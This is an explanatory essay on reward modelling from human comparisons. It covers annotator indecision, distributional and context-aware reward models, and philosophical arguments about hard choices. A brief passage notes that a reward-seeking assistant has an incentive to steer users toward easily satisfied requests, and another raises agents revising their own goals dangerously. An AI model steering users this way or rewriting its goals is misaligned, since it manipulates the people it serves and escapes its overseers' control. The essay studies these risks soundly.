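Because the net lead is compared with the total evidence, the same lead can settle one choice and leave another open. Suppose the replies' warmth and information are measured from 0 to 1 and weighted equally. A+ then leads A by 0.05 on both, so the evidence is 0.05 to 0. Against B, the evidence is 0.275 to 0.225. The net lead is 0.05 in both cases, but it is all of the evidence in the first and a tenth of it in the second. If the set fraction is a quarter and the threshold for indifference is below 0.05, the person prefers A+ to A but is conflicted between A+ and B.

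Flanigan and Si used simulated people to test the effect of reported indecision. Each person had to choose among five candidates described by five features. The program learned how much weight each person gave each feature, picking the comparisons it expected to be most informative. It assumed the Bradley–Terry model, but the simulated people departed from that model whenever they were undecided and had to choose. The table shows the resulting loss in utility as a share of the range between the best and worst choices.

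| How undecided people choose | Average loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that favours one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned rule usually made good choices but could make very bad ones in particular cases. The estimated weights were also off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error, which matters if developers want to interpret them.

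The program learned much faster when the simulated people could report indecision. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error in the weights fell to 0.014 after 100 questions, out of a maximum of 2. The error was 0.16 with forced choices, even though these followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and 0.34 when the program discarded undecided answers. Splitting the single "undecided" answer into indifference and conflict made almost no difference.

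An "undecided" answer can be informative because it puts both a lower and an upper bound on the weights. Suppose A leads B by 0.5 on warmth and trails by 0.5 on information, and the set fraction is again a quarter. If the person reports a conflict and makes no mistakes, her weight on warmth must lie between 0.375 and 0.625. A forced choice of A suggests only that this weight is probably above 0.5.

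The advantage disappears when people are undecided about almost everything. At the highest thresholds Flanigan and Si tried, forced choices worked better because nearly every reported answer was "undecided" and so revealed little. That result assumes that people make well-behaved random errors when forced to choose, even if they are undecided, which the researchers consider least plausible in this situation. Discarding the undecided answers is risky at any level, because the remaining questions are not a random sample and the estimated weights may never converge on the true ones.

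They also identify a problem that an extra button would not solve, which is that some priorities concern the pattern of decisions rather than any single one. Suppose a rule must give each of two goods to one of two people, and someone mainly wants both people to get something. If she is asked who should get one good without knowing who gets the other, that priority gives her no reason to favour either person. If one of them is her relative and she slightly favours family, her answers will reflect only that preference, and a program that fits them perfectly will give both goods to the relative. An annotator who thinks grieving users should receive a mixture of warm and informative replies faces a similar problem, because she judges one pair at a time.

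### Annotators who want to save effort

Flanigan and Si acknowledge that people may overuse "cannot decide" to avoid thinking, but their simulated people never do. There is some evidence that the hesitation is real. They reviewed interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney decisions, and found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or calling the choice difficult, in 18 of them.

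Without a "cannot decide" button, annotators can still avoid effort by clicking at random. Suppose they choose A over a poor reply C 90% of the time when they are careful, but make no effort on 30% of pairs. If they have to choose and click at random on those pairs, A wins 78% of the time overall, and the fitted reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.27. If they answer "cannot decide" instead and developers count that as half a win for each reply, the gap is also 1.27. If developers discard those answers, it returns to 2.20. The button therefore does harm mainly if it makes annotators skip more pairs, or if they skip the long and difficult ones and developers discard the answers, leaving a dataset of easy cases.

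Methods that learn more from "cannot decide" are also more vulnerable to its misuse. In the last example from Flanigan and Si's model, if a person who gives warmth a weight of 0.8 reported a conflict to save time, the program would put that weight between 0.375 and 0.625. Drago and colleagues' model would similarly treat the person's answer as evidence that the objectives conflict.

Developers can check for this by mixing in pairs such as A+ and A, where A+ is A with a useful addition. An annotator who finds A and B incomparable should still choose A+ over A, whereas one who is saving effort will tend to skip both comparisons. Paying the same for every answer would not remove the incentive to skip, because skipping is still quicker. Developers would therefore have to monitor how often each annotator skips these easy pairs.

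## Reward models with a spread of scores or added context

A "cannot decide" button only helps with new data, and most existing datasets contain nothing but forced choices. Other proposals keep ordinary comparisons and change what the reward model learns from them. Some give each reply a range of possible scores. Others resolve ambiguous questions by supplying the context an annotator might have had in mind.

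### A distribution of scores for each reply

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the Borda-count theorem, also proposed distributional preference learning. For each reply, the reward model outputs a probability distribution over the scores that different annotators or criteria would give it. The distribution can stay wide however many comparisons developers collect, because its width doesn't represent a shortage of data.

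In one version the distribution is a normal curve, and the model outputs its mean μ and standard deviation s. The predicted chance that A wins is the chance that a random draw from A's curve exceeds an independent draw from B's:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, as the logistic function does. Training uses the usual loss, with this probability in place of the Bradley–Terry one. The other version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so its distributions can have more than one peak.

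The researchers tested both versions on the dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between replies rather than from hidden context. For the normal-distribution version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined figure shows that the model detected the conflict between the two criteria without labels for which one applied to each comparison.

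A cautious policy could use the spread by ranking replies by a low quantile, such as the score that a reply exceeds 99% of the time, which is μ − 2.33s for a normal curve. Suppose a harmful but informative reply has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful reply has the higher mean, but its 1% quantile is −2.65, compared with −0.16 for the refusal. The table shows how often each model preferred the harmful reply to a "jailbreak" prompt.

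| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

All the improvement came from the cautious ranking. When the researchers ranked replies by the mean, both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one.

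Caution makes sense when one of the criteria is a safety limit, but it is harder to defend for the bereaved user. A cautious policy would pick the compromise reply M, which scores 5.4 at every weight, because the scores of the warm reply A and the informative reply B could each fall close to 5. As in the earlier example, an annotator who settles on a weight would never choose M from the three.

### How often annotators diverge

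*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement in two datasets built mainly from real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the replies in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each reply separately. The paper counted a pair as diverging if annotators favoured different replies and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

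They then read samples of these pairs to find the causes, of which a pair could have several.

| Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between annotators reflects individual tastes rather than annotation errors. They compare different people, so their evidence can't show how firm each person's tastes are.

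Ordinary reward models treated pairs that annotators disagreed on much like pairs they agreed on. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores, scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on which was better. The average gap was 1.34 points when some annotators strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other.

The researchers also tested whether a small score gap could identify strongly diverging pairs. They measured the chance that a method rates a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Every ordinary model scored below that. Training on all the labels instead of the majority verdict didn't help. In MultiPref, it lowered the Bradley–Terry model's confidence on agreed pairs too, from 79% to 67%.

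Zhang and colleagues' own mean-and-variance model uses graded answers. It treats a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant preference. The model is trained to predict the share of annotators who gave each answer. During training, it also treats the scores of the two replies as positively correlated, more strongly when more annotators called the pair a tie.

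| Model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detecting divergence | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detecting divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Original normal version of distributional preference learning | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier that predicts the distribution of 1–5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

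The new model detected more divergence without losing accuracy, but with a score of 0.615, it still ordered almost four in ten such cases wrongly.

Newer models allow more complicated distributions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) interprets a wide distribution as uncertainty and several peaks as disagreement between annotators. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that its learned distributions had several peaks more often on HelpSteer2 examples where people disagreed more. Two peaks naturally represent two groups with firm, differing views, but they fit less well for a single annotator without an exact weight, whose acceptable scores for a reply form a continuous range.

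### Estimating disagreement with a language model

Few developers can pay several people to judge every pair. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had a language model, Llama 3 70B, produce ten judgements of each pair instead. They converted the split into a margin m, which is 1 if all ten judgements agree, 0.4 if they split 7–3 and 0 if they split evenly. The training loss then becomes:

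loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

This regularisation requires a larger score gap when the synthetic judges agree. If the chosen reply scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the scores further apart.

To test the method, three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each reply in 150 pairs. For the 106 pairs where the prompt had several valid answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For the 34 of those pairs from unfamiliar datasets, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38. It barely changed for prompts with one correct answer.

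However, the method still pushes the scores of a contested pair apart after a single human choice, because a margin of zero leaves the ordinary loss unchanged. The margin also doesn't depend on which reply the synthetic judges favoured. If a person picks B and all ten judgements favour A, training pushes B's score up harder than it would if the judgements were split.

Agreement among synthetic judgments may also reflect the language model more than people, since models in the kidney experiments gave nearly the same answer every time. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can approximate the variety in human judgments, and they offer the method as a stopgap for developers who can't afford more annotation.

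### The same choice rate from different spreads

Even accurate choice rates don't determine how widely scores are spread. Suppose A's mean score is 1 point above B's and the combined standard deviation, the square root in the formula above, is also 1. The predicted choice rate is Φ(1/1), or 84%. If both are 4 instead, the rate is Φ(4/4), which is also 84%. In the first case, A has a small advantage and people disagree mildly, while in the second, most people see a large advantage for A and a minority see a large one for B.

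Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number changes no choice rate. A single multiplier for the whole dataset would not affect rankings, because it preserves the order of both the means and the cautious scores. But annotators compare only replies to the same prompt, so each prompt could have a different multiplier without changing any choice rate. A wider spread on a question about grief than on one about cooking is therefore no evidence that grief divides people more, unless something else puts the two prompts on a common scale.

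Graded answers can separate the two 84% cases. Applying Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs gives these predictions:

| Answer | Lead 1, combined standard deviation 1 | Lead 4, combined standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 31% | 73% |
| A slightly better | 38% | 8% |
| Tie | 24% | 6% |
| B slightly better | 6% | 5% |
| B significantly better | 1% | 8% |

This works only if "significantly better" means the same size of difference to everyone.

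Fang and colleagues instead add two yes-or-no labels for individual replies, which record whether each reply passes a low and a high standard of quality. If the standards are τ₁ and τ₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the two pass rates, then:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the two standards are at 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements put a reply above the first and 50% put it above the second, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation of its score are both 1. If the pass rates are 60% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 3.9.

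Their model outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with diverging preferences. Existing datasets often lack such labels, so the researchers took them from other reward models and language-model judges. These sources give each reply one overall score, which can set the scale but contains little information about how people differ.

Knowing the spread still wouldn't show whether annotators are firm or undecided. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analyse a 50–50 split that could come from random noise, from two firm camps or from people who would rather not choose and flip a coin. Repeated questions identify the firm camps, and the researchers use them to measure the amount of lasting disagreement, τ:

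τ / 2 = rate at which two different people disagree − rate at which one person disagrees with herself

If people split into two equal and firm camps, the first rate is 50% and the second is zero, so τ is 1. With noise or coin flips, both rates are 50% and τ is zero. An option to abstain separates noise from coin flips, because only people who would rather not choose will use it.

In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, a program had to decide whether to treat a split as noise, personalise the model or ask for more information. It did little better than chance with ordinary labels alone, and succeeded reliably only when it had both repeated answers and abstentions. Each question had 512 ordinary labels, far more than developers collect for a pair. The theory also assumes that undecided people are equally likely to pick either option and that repeated answers are independent, and it groups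 ties, refusals and incomparability together.

### Settling the criterion before comparing

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that a distribution leaves an ambiguous comparison unresolved. They propose specifying the context first, for instance by stating a criterion or describing the user, and then comparing the replies in that context.

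They show that the error in the predicted score gap is at most the sum of two parts. When one context is correct, the bound is:

total error ≤ error in the correct context + difference between the predicted gaps in the correct and the guessed context

Suppose the bereaved user has to arrange the funeral alone, which makes B 4 points better than A. Given that context, the reward model would score B 3 points higher. But it wrongly infers that a sister is making the arrangements, so it scores A 3 points higher. The first part of the error, from misscoring the replies in the right context, is 1 point, and the second, from inferring the wrong context, is 6. Scoring the replies more accurately could remove only the first part, whereas asking the user who is arranging the funeral would remove the second.

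A more detailed context makes the responses easier to compare, but it is harder for the model to guess. At the extreme, the context could be "the preferred response is B", which leaves nothing to compare but requires the model to guess the answer.

To test whether reward models use context, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples in which the better reply depends on the context. In one example, both replies begin an essay on pineapple pizza, but one suits a student who needs nutritional facts and history, while the other suits a student who needs economic arguments. Human checkers agreed with the intended answers at least 95% of the time.

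| Model | No context | With a stated criterion | With a described scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7 billion parameters | 51% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral model after training on similar examples | 51% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Models could also ignore the context. When instructed to rate bad replies higher, the original Mistral model still matched the usual preference 65% of the time on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' comparisons.

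Guessing the context is harder than using it. When GPT-4 wrote contexts for Chatbot Arena comparisons from the prompt and replies, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which reply the user chose, but those contexts may partly reveal the choice.

A developer might learn the context from a user's earlier choices instead. In Pitis and colleagues' test with five invented users, accuracy was 53% without a profile, 76% with a profile inferred from 32 choices and 80% with the true profile. The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) itself infers a shared criterion from example comparisons. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) sort annotations into groups with similar values and give each group its own representation and noise level.

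However, reward models can still make wrong predictions when they have enough information about a user. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested reward models on pairs chosen so that a user's values and style preferences were enough to identify the answer. Given both, the models reached at most 75% accuracy.

Context can settle a comparison when the annotator lacks a fact or doesn't know what "helpful" covers. It can also separate annotators who disagree because they imagine different users. It can't settle a comparison when the annotator is indifferent, and a description of the user won't give her an opinion if she has none. She may know everything about the bereaved user and still have no exact rate for trading warmth against information. Only an instruction such as "give warmth 55% of the weight" would then decide the comparison, and the developer would have made that choice for her.

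Pitis and colleagues' method doesn't represent this last case. It assumes that every reply has a numerical utility once the user's intent is fixed, so preferences are complete within each context. The pizza examples can't test that assumption, because they were designed to have a clear answer in each context.

### Whether a spread of scores represents vagueness

Giving each reply its own distribution of scores has the same weakness as the interval order. If each reply's score is drawn independently from its own range, no set of ranges can make the improved reply A+ always beat A, and B+ always beat B, while still allowing either reply to win in every comparison between a version of A and a version of B.

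The same conflict arises with normal curves, even though they have no fixed range. Suppose A and B have equal means, and A+ and B+ both have means 1 point higher. For A+ to beat A and B+ to beat B 99% of the time, the variances in each pair must add up to about 0.18. For A+ to beat B and B+ to beat A only 75% of the time, the variances in each pair must add up to about 2.2. Both calculations use the same four variances, so their total would have to be both about 0.37 and about 4.4.

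The solution is to let the scores of A and A+ vary together, as they do when an annotator's weight on warmth shifts. But *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices can't identify the correlations between normally distributed utilities, and proposes asking people to choose the best of three.

A reward model can also link the scores of the two replies. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to learn a distribution over the weights of several objectives for each prompt. The model applies the same draw of weights to both replies, so a change in the weights affects both scores together. The possible weightings resemble a set of sharpenings, the admissible ways of making "helpful" precise. But the training still passes the resulting scores through the Bradley–Terry formula, and the model produces a single reward for each reply.

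Any such summary restores a complete order. In the example where the weight on warmth runs from 0.4 to 0.6, ranking by the mean score puts A+ (6) above B (5.5), although B scores higher at some acceptable weights. Ranking by a cautious quantile does the same. Requiring A+ to score higher than B at every acceptable weight would leave the two unranked.

A learned distribution doesn't determine which weights are acceptable. It may give some probability to every weight, including one that ignores information completely, so requiring agreement across all of them would leave almost every trade-off open. The developer has to choose a cut-off, such as agreement across 95% of the distribution. That percentage measures how often a weight would explain people's choices, but whether a sharpening is admissible depends on what "helpful" means. The cut-off could therefore exclude a rare weight that is a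 legitimate reading of the word, or include a common one that reflects a shared habit such as preferring longer replies.

Leaving a pair undecided also creates a practical problem, because reinforcement learning needs a number for every reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a distributional model to find diverging examples, which developers could remove from reinforcement learning or handle separately. Removing them avoids rewarding one side of a dispute, but the language model will still answer those prompts based on its other training.

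## Hard choices and proposals to look beyond preference rankings

If developers leave a disputed pair out of training, the chatbot gets no guidance on it, and if they score it, the chatbot may learn a preference that nobody has. Some philosophers conclude that better labels and more flexible scores can't solve this problem, because in some choices people have no preference for a model to learn. They propose that systems return such choices to people, or that developers aim at something other than preferences.

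### Returning hard choices to people

*Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) starts from Chang's theory that two options can be on a par. Machine learning needs an objective function, which gives every outcome a single number so that a program can rank the outcomes. Reinforcement learning often adds the "reward hypothesis", the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of such numbers. Single numbers can't represent parity, so Goodman concludes that the reward hypothesis fails for hard choices.

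Goodman mainly criticizes inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a person's reward function from her behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines that start out uncertain about human values and learn them by watching people choose. Goodman objects that a person facing a hard choice may have no preference until she chooses. If Chang is right that people can create a reason by committing to an option, no record of earlier choices will contain that reason.

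Goodman applies this to a program that recommends job candidates. Its developers might define fairness as recommending men and women at the same rate, or as recommending the same share of the suitable men as of the suitable women. If 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women are suitable, recommending everyone suitable satisfies the second definition but not the first. Goodman thinks such definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one before a program can apply it.

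The conflict between the definitions doesn't show that they are on a par, since one of them might still be better. Goodman's case also depends on the claim that fairness has no single correct meaning. His conclusion still allows programs to apply a definition once people have chosen it. For reward models, it implies that people should decide how much information is worth giving up for warmth, and that they can't get the answer from a fitted score.

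In her 2024 chapter *Human in the Loop!*, which Wang quotes, Chang writes that a machine facing a hard choice should "halt its processing and await human input". She defends the idea in *Ruth Chang*, an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell. The interviewer objects that a system that forces a ranking would still do well in easy cases. Chang compares such a system to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice might be reasonable, but the child would end up living the life the parents had in mind. She proposes teaching models to recognise hard choices and present them to people, which she expects to be expensive.

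Recognising parity may require new kinds of data. In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that parity is not transitive, so they think datasets would have to record it as a relation between two options, like "A loves B". This may overstate the difficulty, because Drago and colleagues' model predicts incomparability from each option's own scores. Laitinen and Sahlgren also argue that robots cannot create reasons by committing to an option, so a robot that recognised parity would still need another way to choose.

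### Wang's argument

Wang agrees that current AI agents can't deal with hard choices but thinks Goodman and Chang argue for this badly. He objects that Chang doesn't say which kind of AI she means, and that Goodman discusses only supervised and reinforcement learning. He also asks why a machine must recognise hard choices when nobody has required this of ordinary software. Finally, Goodman and Chang define hard choices in terms of reasons for action, but Wang holds that no current AI responds to reasons. A self-driving car may always arrive late rather than risk killing a pedestrian, but this doesn't show that it acts for the reasons a human driver would have.

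His own argument starts from how agents with several objectives choose:

1. Some options are incomparable, or "incommensurable" in Wang's terms.
2. Current AI agents choose by optimising, using either a single weighted objective or a Pareto method.
3. A single weighted objective presupposes completeness, so it can't leave two options incomparable.
4. A Pareto method keeps every undominated option, meaning every option that no other matches on all objectives and beats on at least one. It can't tell whether the options it keeps are incomparable, equal or clearly ranked.
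5. No later step in the process makes these distinctions.
6. So agents designed as optimisers can't identify hard choices.

The third premise describes much of today's engineering. A self-driving car's planner typically adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and takes the route with the best total. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and Wang notes that nobody claims the result is a defensible ethical judgement.

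His example for the fourth premise is the choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The choice is easy, but a Pareto method keeps both options because each is better on one objective. A Pareto method also can't distinguish incomparability from equality. Someone choosing between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges might be indifferent or might find the bundles incomparable, and in both cases neither bundle dominates the other.

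Developers also cannot identify hard choices by looking for cases where an agent gives its options nearly equal probabilities, because uncertainty and equality produce the same pattern.

### Three problems for alignment

Wang derives three problems from this limitation, one of which he calls the blockage problem. If all ethicists were completely certain that efficiency and fairness both matter and that no exact exchange rate between them is correct, an agent that weighted them 50:50 would misrepresent that consensus. Better evidence or a fairer vote couldn't fix this, because the ethicists would be neither uncertain nor divided. A few moral theories, such as pure utilitarianism, avoid the problem because they leave no hard choices.

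The untrustworthiness problem, according to Wang, is that we may hesitate to trust an agent that never finds a choice hard. We would likewise suspect that something was wrong with Sartre's student if he had found it easy to choose between his mother and the war. This is the least convincing of the three problems. Our distrust doesn't show that the agent decides badly, and an agent could win our trust by calling choices hard without handling them any better.

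The unreliability problem applies to reward models because a recorded choice doesn't show whether the person had a preference. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may even have found the choice hard at first and come to prefer Lisbon by thinking more about what they wanted.

Wang doubts that an "incommensurable" button would help, because ordinary respondents would have to carefully distinguish incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty. Experts might manage this, but a small group of them wouldn't represent the public. However, annotators don't need to understand the concept if researchers infer incommensurability from linked comparisons, such as A+ (a slightly improved A) against A and A+ against B. Wang replies in effect that choices alone can never separate incommensurability from uncertainty, and annotators' mistakes do make such tests difficult. Still, this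 is a better reason to collect several kinds of evidence on a sample of pairs than to give up on identifying incommensurability.

### A jury of reward models

Wang suggests identifying hard choices with an ensemble, a group of reward models that have slightly different weights and judge the same options. The agent has a preference only if all the models agree, whereas ordinary ensembles combine their members' answers by voting or averaging. He takes the idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking.

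Suppose three reward models score the replies to the bereaved user, with weights on warmth of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their rankings of A and B differ, and still differ when A+ replaces A, so the agent marks both choices as hard. Reply C scores 7 for warmth and 9 for information, while A scores 8 and 3. A Pareto method keeps both A and C, because A is warmer. But C's total is at least 7.8 at all three weights and A's is at most 6, so all three models rank C above A.

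This example also weakens the fifth premise of Wang's argument. Each member of the ensemble is an ordinary optimiser with a complete ranking, and comparing their rankings is a simple further step. The limitation therefore applies to agents that use one set of weights or accept every possible weighting, as Pareto methods do, but not to everything built from optimisers.

The ensemble can also mistake indifference for a hard choice. Suppose someone values two apples exactly as much as three oranges. If the models use different exchange rates between the fruits, they will disagree, and the agent will wrongly mark her choice as hard. Developers therefore need to know how precise her preferences are before they choose the models. The ensemble can represent her hard choices, but it can't identify them unless the right weights come from another source. Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual possibility,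 doesn't test it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

### Could a system settle a hard choice itself?

An agent that recognises a hard choice still has to act. It can flip a coin or apply an arbitrary weighting, but Wang doesn't count either as resolving the choice. To resolve it, the agent must come to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning new facts. People do this by reconsidering their goals. If Sartre's student had decided through reflection to fight, he would also have changed what kind of person he was.

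Wang thinks that no current AI agent can do this, because none can change its objectives as independently as people can. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but within learning procedures that humans designed for human purposes. He assumes this limitation based on expert opinion and doesn't prove it.

Wang is also unsure whether developers should try to remove it. An agent that can revise its goals might revise them in dangerous ways, and its decisions would be harder to explain. People may also want to keep some value trade-offs for themselves, however capable the agent. Wang sees a reason to let agents resolve hard choices only where asking a human is impractical and random picking is inappropriate. There might be another reason if we ever hold agents accountable for their choices, because a random pick doesn't come from the agent's own deliberation.

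### How far the argument reaches language models

Wang doesn't claim that his argument about optimisers applies directly to language models. A chatbot that recommends Lisbon predicts text and, in his view, plays the role of someone making a decision, without itself trying to enjoy the weather or save money. It can also say that a choice is hard and explain what favours each side.

A complete ranking of replies therefore doesn't require a complete ranking of the options they discuss. If a user asks whether to visit Lisbon or Barcelona, a reward model can give its highest score to a reply that calls neither city better and asks what she wants from the trip. In such cases, Chang's demand that systems present hard choices to people is compatible with an ordinary reward model, provided annotators favour such replies.

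The reward model is a single scale, so the third premise fully applies to it. Wang similarly points out that training methods that balance accuracy against other goals, or follow a written list of principles, settle the trade-offs during training by building them into a scalar reward. A reward model can give higher scores to replies that leave the choice of city open, but its scores still settle how any two such replies compare.

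The distinction between advising and deciding also becomes less useful when a language model acts for the user. If an agent books the flight to Lisbon, it has settled the traveller's choice, whether or not it has objectives of its own. This is true even if, as Wang maintains, such agents work like ordinary language models underneath.

### A standard for assistants in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should not treat preferences as the ultimate target. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a rich one without political freedom may have no preference. When people do have preferences, they construct them from values and reasons that a ranking leaves out.

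They accept that a scalar reward can be adequate in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade their values against one another. But a general assistant works across many settings, and its user's preferences may change or conflict. They propose that it should meet the standards of its role, as set by the ideal of a good assistant.

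On their account, a good assistant respects the user's values as well as those of other people, and doesn't assume that it knows her preferences. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her make an informed decision, stays neutral about the answer and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. Society would have to agree on the details of such standards.

This changes how we should interpret annotation more than it changes the procedure. Annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not which reply they personally want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that existing methods already use comparisons as evidence about a standard, even if developers describe the result as alignment with human preferences. Developers can therefore train a good assistant by collecting judgements about how an ideal assistant would behave.

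They also see a possible use for incomplete preferences in the AI system itself. A general assistant that seeks reward across many tasks has an incentive to steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. If it had preferences within each task but none between different sequences of tasks, it would lose that incentive. How to build such a system at scale remains unclear.

Wang objects that the standards of a role can produce hard choices too. "Be a good assistant" doesn't specify how much practical information a warm reply to a bereaved user may leave out. A good assistant should respect a user's autonomy and protect her from harm, but these aims can conflict, and there is no exact rate for trading them off. If annotators compare replies by this standard and developers fit the Bradley–Terry model, undecided comparisons will affect the scores as before.

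The objection shows that the new target doesn't remove vagueness, but it can still help. A standard may be vague about which reply is best yet clear that the assistant shouldn't hide a hard choice. Wang also says that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat incommensurability as a form of bounded rationality, which seems unfair because they argue that rational people need not have complete preferences.

### What annotators are there to do

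The right response to an undecided answer may depend on why developers asked the annotator. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to assess, provide independent evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

InstructGPT mostly used annotators to extend its designers' judgement. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Anthropic's early work came closer to treating annotators' judgements as evidence, since it let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit. Annotators can also have authority, like a "mini-legislature" in Coyne's comparison, but only if they represent the population and the designers agree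 to be bound by their judgements.

Annotators can also hesitate because their role is unclear. InstructGPT's instructions called for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs, but Coyne argues that annotators couldn't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. He suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

Coyne doesn't discuss undecided answers or abstention. The last column of the table is an inference from the three roles.

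| Annotator's role | Whom or what the answer should reflect | What an undecided answer could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | The designers' view | A question to the designers and a clearer guideline |
| Giving evidence about a fact | The fact | More uncertainty, then more evidence or an expert |
| Giving evidence about a community's views | The spread of views | A separate count of undecided people |
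| Exercising authority | The annotators' own decision | An abstention that designers don't convert into a vote |

If annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgement to new cases, their hesitation may only mean that the guidelines don't cover the case. InstructGPT's annotators could raise edge cases with the researchers in a shared chat room. The designers may be undecided too. They can then commit to a rule, as Goodman recommends, but the rule expresses a new decision rather than a view the annotators had missed.

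An undecided answer to a factual question, such as whether a medicine dose is correct, should lower confidence in the label. When the question is about community standards, however, indecision is part of what developers are trying to measure. If 40 people choose A, 30 choose B and 30 can't decide, splitting the undecided answers evenly gives a record of 55 to 45, which no longer shows how many people couldn't decide.

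If annotators have authority, forcing them to choose would override their decision to abstain. But if they can abstain, developers need a rule for counting abstentions. Suppose 25 annotators choose A, 15 choose B and 60 abstain. A wins 62.5% of the votes cast but has the support of only a quarter of the group. Developers could require a minimum turnout, or allow the model to give either kind of reply. But an abstention doesn't show that the annotator finds both acceptable, because she may not have understood the question.

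Coyne recommends separate annotation procedures for different qualities. For example, annotators could extend the designers' own judgement on style but provide evidence on accuracy. This could prevent some confusion, but the designers would still have to combine the results. Coyne accepts that weighting conflicting values then raises the same question about whose judgement should count. In the bereavement example, separate procedures might establish how warm and how informative each reply is, but not which reply is better.

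### When an arbitrary pick is reasonable

Many hard choices don't matter enough to hand back to a person. Wang thinks flipping a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona is entirely appropriate, although he says Chang would still find something wrong with it. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its purpose and could cause an accident.

In conversation, clarifying questions also take up users' time and can annoy them. Suppose a question makes the conversation half a point worse for every user, but improves the reply by 4 points for those whose answer changes it. If that is one user in ten, the average benefit is 0.4 points, which is less than the half point lost, so the chatbot should not ask. If it is one in four, the average benefit is 1 point and it should ask. The bereaved user can easily say whether a relative is arranging the funeral, but asking how she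 would trade warmth against information may only give her another hard choice.

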